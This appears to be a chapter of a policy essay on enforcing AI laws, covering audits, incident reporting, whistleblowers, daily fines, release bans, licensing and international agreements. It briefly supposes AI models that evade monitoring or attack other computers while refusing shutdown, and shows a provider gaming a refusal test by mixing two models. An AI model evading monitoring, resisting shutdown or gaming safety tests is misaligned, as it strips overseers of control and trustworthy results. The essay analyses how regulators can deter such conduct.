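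### Auditors, tests and incident reports

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to US Senate leaders in September to ask for mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards written by the government. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether AI companies follow even their own commitments.

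The experiment in Gujarat showed that an audit's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. A House draft that Roll Call (2026) described in June would make developers with more than US$500 million in revenue hire an outside verifier. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a plan for a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to license the auditors. But licences did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while plants could choose them. An AI law could copy the reform that worked there by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests.

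Testing a model is harder than measuring the dust from a boiler, because a company can train the model to do well on a test it knows. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator kept its test questions and their weighting secret, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few. A simulation can only suggest what might happen, but this result is a reason to keep some questions secret and to check whether the secrecy helps.

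AI companies object that auditors and regulators would demand too much of their data, while outside evaluators say that companies give them inconsistent access, for days rather than weeks.

Incident reports can reveal what an audit missed. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the rules of the EU and nineteen countries where no company builds the most advanced models, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They argue that a reporting duty needs four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty to report serious AI incidents, and the existing duties are incomplete. European data protection law has all four parts, with a deadline of 72 hours.

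Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither requires companies to report near misses. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually. A law could fix both gaps by requiring a short confidential report whenever a company loses control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The regulator would receive many trivial reports and need enough staff to pick out the serious ones.

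### What outsiders learn from insiders

Audits and incident reports rely on employees who are willing to talk. By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had confirmed the departure of three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about their dismissal.

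ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' explanations for the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company's stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

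Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers disclosed. Companies do have secrets to protect, including some that would help attackers. But the dismissals could make violations harder to detect even if OpenAI was right. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously.

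Others investigating the break-in also depended on OpenAI. In August, Congressman Greg Casar asked the company to release logs of its security incidents. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not released them and had referred him to its own blog post and technical presentation, and to the studies by METR and Redwood Research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's attorney general has since tried to change that with a subpoena and a lawsuit.

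Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 reduced the number of employees it protects as whistleblowers. The law covers reports of serious danger made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention evaluators such as METR.

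A better law could protect employees who speak to an approved evaluator and let an independent arbitrator decide confidentially whether a disclosure went too far. Companies could fairly object that this would expose secrets to more people, but the law could limit that risk by making evaluators liable for leaks.

### Making inaction difficult

Governments have been quicker to set up bodies that test AI than to let those bodies act on the results. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests in the survey, but only on models that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a company to fix a serious flaw.

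Other results of the survey point the same way:

- Only six of 136 provisions on evaluation are binding law, and just two of the six apply to the company that built the model.
- Ninety of the 136 mention self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent evaluator.
- Of 127 prohibitions on AI uses, abilities or outcomes, 56 percent do not say who would notice a violation.

The survey records what official texts provide for, not how often anyone enforces them. A body without enforcement powers may also get more cooperation, because companies have less to fear from showing it their models. To keep that advantage, one body could test models and another could punish violations, provided that the second must respond to whatever the first finds.

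A deadline could force that response. For example, a law could give the regulator 90 days after a bad test result to open a case or explain why it will not. But a deadline does little if nothing happens when it passes. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* analyses a bill that gives the US National Security Agency 21 days to test new models. The bill does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished by then, and companies could release their models anyway.

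Legislators can also make a penalty start automatically unless the regulator stops it. This spares the regulator most of the work of starting a case, and means it must act visibly to excuse a company. The EU tried this with deficit fines in 2011, but the Commission avoided the effect by proposing fines of zero. A minimum penalty would prevent this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with a penalty of at least US$1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without complying with a federal evaluation programme.

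Automatic penalties are best kept for clear duties, such as filing a report on time or letting an evaluator in, where anyone can see whether a company has complied. They are too blunt for questions of judgement, such as whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Experts may disagree about the answer, and the company deserves a hearing before it is penalised.

Regulators will still need to grant some waivers. If they had to publish each one with the company's name, the violation, the reason and an expiry date, outsiders could check whether companies with the same excuse got the same treatment. Regulators could delay publishing details that would help an attacker. Officials might respond by giving the same vague reason every time, so a court or state auditor should be able to reject it.

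An enforcer also needs money that its opponents can't easily take away. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies need staff who can test systems before and after release, and funding that continues after the first announcement. New York's consumer department received no new resources for its hiring law. A yearly charge on large AI developers would provide a steadier income than an annual budget vote, though a regulator funded by the industry may become reluctant to harm it.

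Senators disagree about which agency should enforce AI rules. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group wants the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure rules. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Federal Trade Commission already has lawyers and experience suing companies. A new department could hire more AI specialists, but the president would choose its head and might prefer someone friendly to the industry.

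Letting several bodies sue makes it less likely that none of them will act on a violation. If three enforcers each had an independent 30 percent chance of acting on a known violation, the chance that at least one acted would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The real chance would be lower because enforcers influence one another and often rely on the same evidence. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says in a summary of the FRONTIER Act that state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' incident reports. That would at least give more enforcers access to the evidence.

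Companies object that different enforcers might interpret the same rule differently. Congress could reduce that problem by writing a single national standard and letting the states help enforce it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would instead override state AI laws. If the federal government then chose not to act, the states could not use those laws to act in its place.

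### Fines by the day and bans on release

Many American proposals would fine companies for each day of a violation. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed daily penalties in a bill in September 2026. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. The highest penalties are in a bill that would let the government order an emergency shutdown, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Rep. Lieu's office).

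The table applies several penalties to a company with a yearly revenue of US$20 billion that breaks one rule for 100 days.

| Law or proposal | Penalty | Total after 100 days | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to US$1 million per violation | Up to US$1 million | 0.005% |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to US$1 million per violation per day | Up to US$100 million | 0.5% |
| 2025 bill | At least US$1 million a day | At least US$100 million | At least 0.5% |
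| Kill switch bill, ordinary violation | Up to US$2 million a day | Up to US$200 million | 1% |
| Kill switch bill, defying a shutdown order | Up to US$20 million a day | Up to US$2 billion | 10% |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to US$600 million | 3% |

A fine of US$1 million a day would be severe for a company with US$500 million in annual revenue. Biometric Update says it is enough to hurt even the largest companies, but that is doubtful for a company with US$20 billion in revenue, which takes in about US$55 million a day. A daily fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat the two more equally.

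Daily fines work best for violations that a company can end, such as withholding a document, because the company saves money by complying sooner. They are less suitable when the harm is immediate. If a company releases a dangerous model's weights without testing the model, others can copy the weights within hours, and the company cannot undo the release.

A regulator could prevent that only by blocking the release. Stan reports that Senate negotiators want the government to have this power. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were also considering a rule that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof.

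The power to block a model would be easy to abuse. An official could delay a disfavoured company's model for months on vague safety grounds and approve a friend's in a week. In a fast-moving market, the delay alone could ruin the company. Legislators could reduce the danger by listing the grounds for a block, setting a time limit and letting the company appeal quickly to a court.

### A ladder of sanctions

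*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher only if it fails. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid with advice at the wide base, where most cases end. The levels above are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. A company that starts to comply moves back down.

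This order protects n, because a company that meant to obey gets advice instead of a fine, which it might resent or come to see as a price. It also saves money for the cases that need it. But persuasion works on an unwilling company only if the regulator can eventually punish it, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to hold a very severe sanction in reserve. Britain's AI Security Institute can offer advice but has no stronger measure to use if a company ignores it. The EU's powers over model providers come much closer to the full range from persuasion to severe sanctions.

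AI companies may doubt that a regulator would impose the harshest penalty, withdrawing a model, because that would also hurt the businesses that use it. Adding penalties just short of withdrawal would help. A regulator could block a company's next model while leaving its existing ones on sale, or stop the company from taking new customers.

Escalating from mild to severe sanctions also takes time, which a regulator may not have if the first violation could be catastrophic. For the most dangerous violations, such as refusing to shut down a model that is attacking other computers, the law should let the regulator start with severe sanctions.

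An enforcement ladder gives officials discretion at every step, so they can keep a favoured company at the bottom indefinitely. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to sue. AI companies would resist sharing security details with campaigners, but a few vetted organisations could fill this role.

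### Rules that companies will accept

Tyler's surveys suggest that people obey more readily when they accept the authority behind a rule. This is less certain for companies. Still, a company that meets a safety standard and then fails an unreliable test will think the rule unfair, and its staff may put less effort into complying next time. Clear standards, equal duties for competitors and a way to challenge mistakes should all help. King & Spalding note that the bill with the 21-day testing period has no procedure for resolving disputes over test results.

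Some governments seem to get companies to comply without binding law. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies read a ministry's guidance as an order. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although companies had resisted at first. Goodwill is only part of the explanation. Companies in Japan and the United Arab Emirates may also be responding to sanctions not stated in the guidance, since the Japanese government is a large customer and the Emirati central bank can take away the licence of a bank that ignores its guidance.

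### A licence that only safe models are worth buying

Regulators usually can't look inside a model and have to judge it by a limited number of tests, so they will pass some bad models and fail some good ones. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), Singh, Rodemann and colleagues worked out when such tests can still keep out every provider that breaks a standard without driving away any that meets it. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. Because the provider knows its own model, it can estimate the licence's value before paying.

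For example, the fee might be US$10 million, and the licence a provider gets for passing might be worth US$30 million. A good model passes 90 percent of the time, so its owner expects to earn US$27 million before the fee and enters. A bad model passes at most 30 percent of the time, so its owner expects at most US$9 million and stays out. If the licence were worth US$50 million, the owner of a bad model could expect up to US$15 million and would enter too. The fee therefore has to rise with the value of the market.

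Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme exists only if the test results that count as failures form a "closed, convex set". Closed means, roughly, that a model exactly on the borderline fails. Convex means that a provider cannot turn two failing models into a passing one by mixing them.

A rule with two requirements can easily break the second condition. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 75 percent of requests for help with weapons and more than 75 percent of requests for help with hacking.

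| | Weapons requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 100% | Fails |
| Model B | 100% | 60% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 80% | 80% | Passes |

The provider passes without improving either model. If the licence's value is the sum of scores for individual answers, its value for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B, so a fee that keeps out both A and B also keeps out the mixture. But that fee also keeps out an honest provider whose single model refuses 80 percent of each. To exclude every failing model with such a fee, the regulator would have to turn away any provider whose two refusal rates add up to 175 percent or less, even one that refuses 85 percent of each.

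This is a problem for safety checklists and for rules that protect the worst-treated group, because both set several requirements at once. The theorem applies only to perfect screening, so a regulator can accept a few mistakes. The regulator could also ban switching between models during a test, if it could detect the switching.

The licence lowers g, the gain from breaking the rule, because selling a bad model is no longer profitable. But a company could still sell without a licence, so somebody has to be willing to stop it.

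### One rule, two designs

Suppose a rule bars a developer from releasing a new model until an outside team has tested whether the model can evade monitoring. Waiting for the test would cost one company US$40 million (g), and its other reasons to obey the rule are worth US$5 million (n). These amounts and the probabilities below are invented.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | The company | The regulator, which pays them from a common fund |
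| How the regulator learns of a missing test | Complaints | A public register of models and test reports |
| Chance of detection (p) | 20% | 70% |
| What happens next | The regulator may sue | A daily fine starts after 30 days unless the regulator publishes a waiver |
| Chance of a penalty after detection (e) | 10% | 90% |
| Sanction (F) | US$200 million | US$100 million |
| Expected sanction (p × e × F) | US$4 million | US$63 million |
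| n plus the expected sanction | US$9 million | US$68 million |

The company skips the test under the first design but takes it under the second, even though the second design's fine is half as large. If the regulator granted waivers so often that e fell below 50 percent, the company would skip the test under the second design too. And if waiting cost the company US$100 million because a rival was about to release a similar model, the second design would fail unless the regulator could block the company's release.

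### Costs of strict enforcement

Detailed AI rules can become outdated quickly. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study partly funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators have assumed that a company understands and controls the technology it uses. But AI agents choose their own methods, so a bank may not foresee what its agent will do. Reed and colleagues therefore think that checks after the event will become ineffective, and that regulators should also supervise the developers who supply the technology.

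A legislature can write the penalties and the duty to respond into law while letting the regulator update the technical tests. The 2025 bill is similar in that lawmakers could later change the amount of computing power that brings a model under its rules. But whoever can update a rule can also weaken it, as EU governments did with the deficit rules in 2005. One safeguard would be to apply each change only to future conduct, so that nobody could use it to excuse a past violation.

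Harsh penalties can also lead companies to hide their mistakes. If a company has a 10 percent chance of being caught hiding an incident and would be fined US$200 million if caught, hiding it costs US$20 million on average. The company will report the incident only if reporting costs less than that. If the law imposed the same US$200 million fine on companies that reported incidents, hiding them would cost less on average. Legislators should therefore fine companies much less if they report incidents promptly and honestly, but still enough to discourage carelessness.

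American aviation offers a model for reporting AI safety incidents. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. In July 2026 Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced a bill that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents alongside mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Voluntary reports are useful for learning about near misses, but a company is unlikely to report something serious that it wants to hide.

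Poorer countries may not have the staff for any of this. Kenya's and Nigeria's bills contain some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in Schwab and colleagues' survey, but neither has passed. Kenya's would create an AI commissioner with the power to enforce the rules. A new office would struggle to test the most advanced models itself, and its government would have little leverage over a foreign company that earned almost nothing in the country.

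Such countries could require a provider to hand over the safety documents it had already given the EU, which would take the provider little extra work. Several of them could also share a testing centre and jointly threaten to restrict a model, since a company would find it harder to give up a whole region than a single country.

### Who would enforce an agreement between powerful states?

Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Two months earlier, according to Barrett, heads of technology companies had urged the UN to act. Independent overseers could help detect violations, but the UN would have trouble imposing sanctions. The Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China, where companies build most of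 the leading models, can each veto its decisions.

Schwab and colleagues discuss two sceptical views. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that serious coordination is not possible because states are rivals and companies control data about their models. It expects that to change only after a cross-border AI crisis.

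Powerful states can still enforce an agreement by threatening to abandon it. Suppose the United States and China agree to delay a dangerous kind of model. Secretly breaking the agreement would give either country a lead worth 30, but if the other found out and resumed its own work, the violator would lose 80. If neither has another reason to comply, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is above 37.5 percent (30 ÷ 80).

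This threat is more credible than a lender's threat to withhold aid, because a state that discovers a rival racing ahead will usually want to resume its own work. So e is close to 1, and the agreement depends mainly on p. The threat fails if the cheating state can gain a decisive lead before the other side notices. Carrying out the threat also ends the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

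Researchers are working on ways to verify, without revealing a model, how much computing power a country or company has used to train it. Some of these methods are built into the chips. They would not detect improvements that come from better algorithms. States would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, and none of the 127 prohibitions in Schwab and colleagues' survey specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies.
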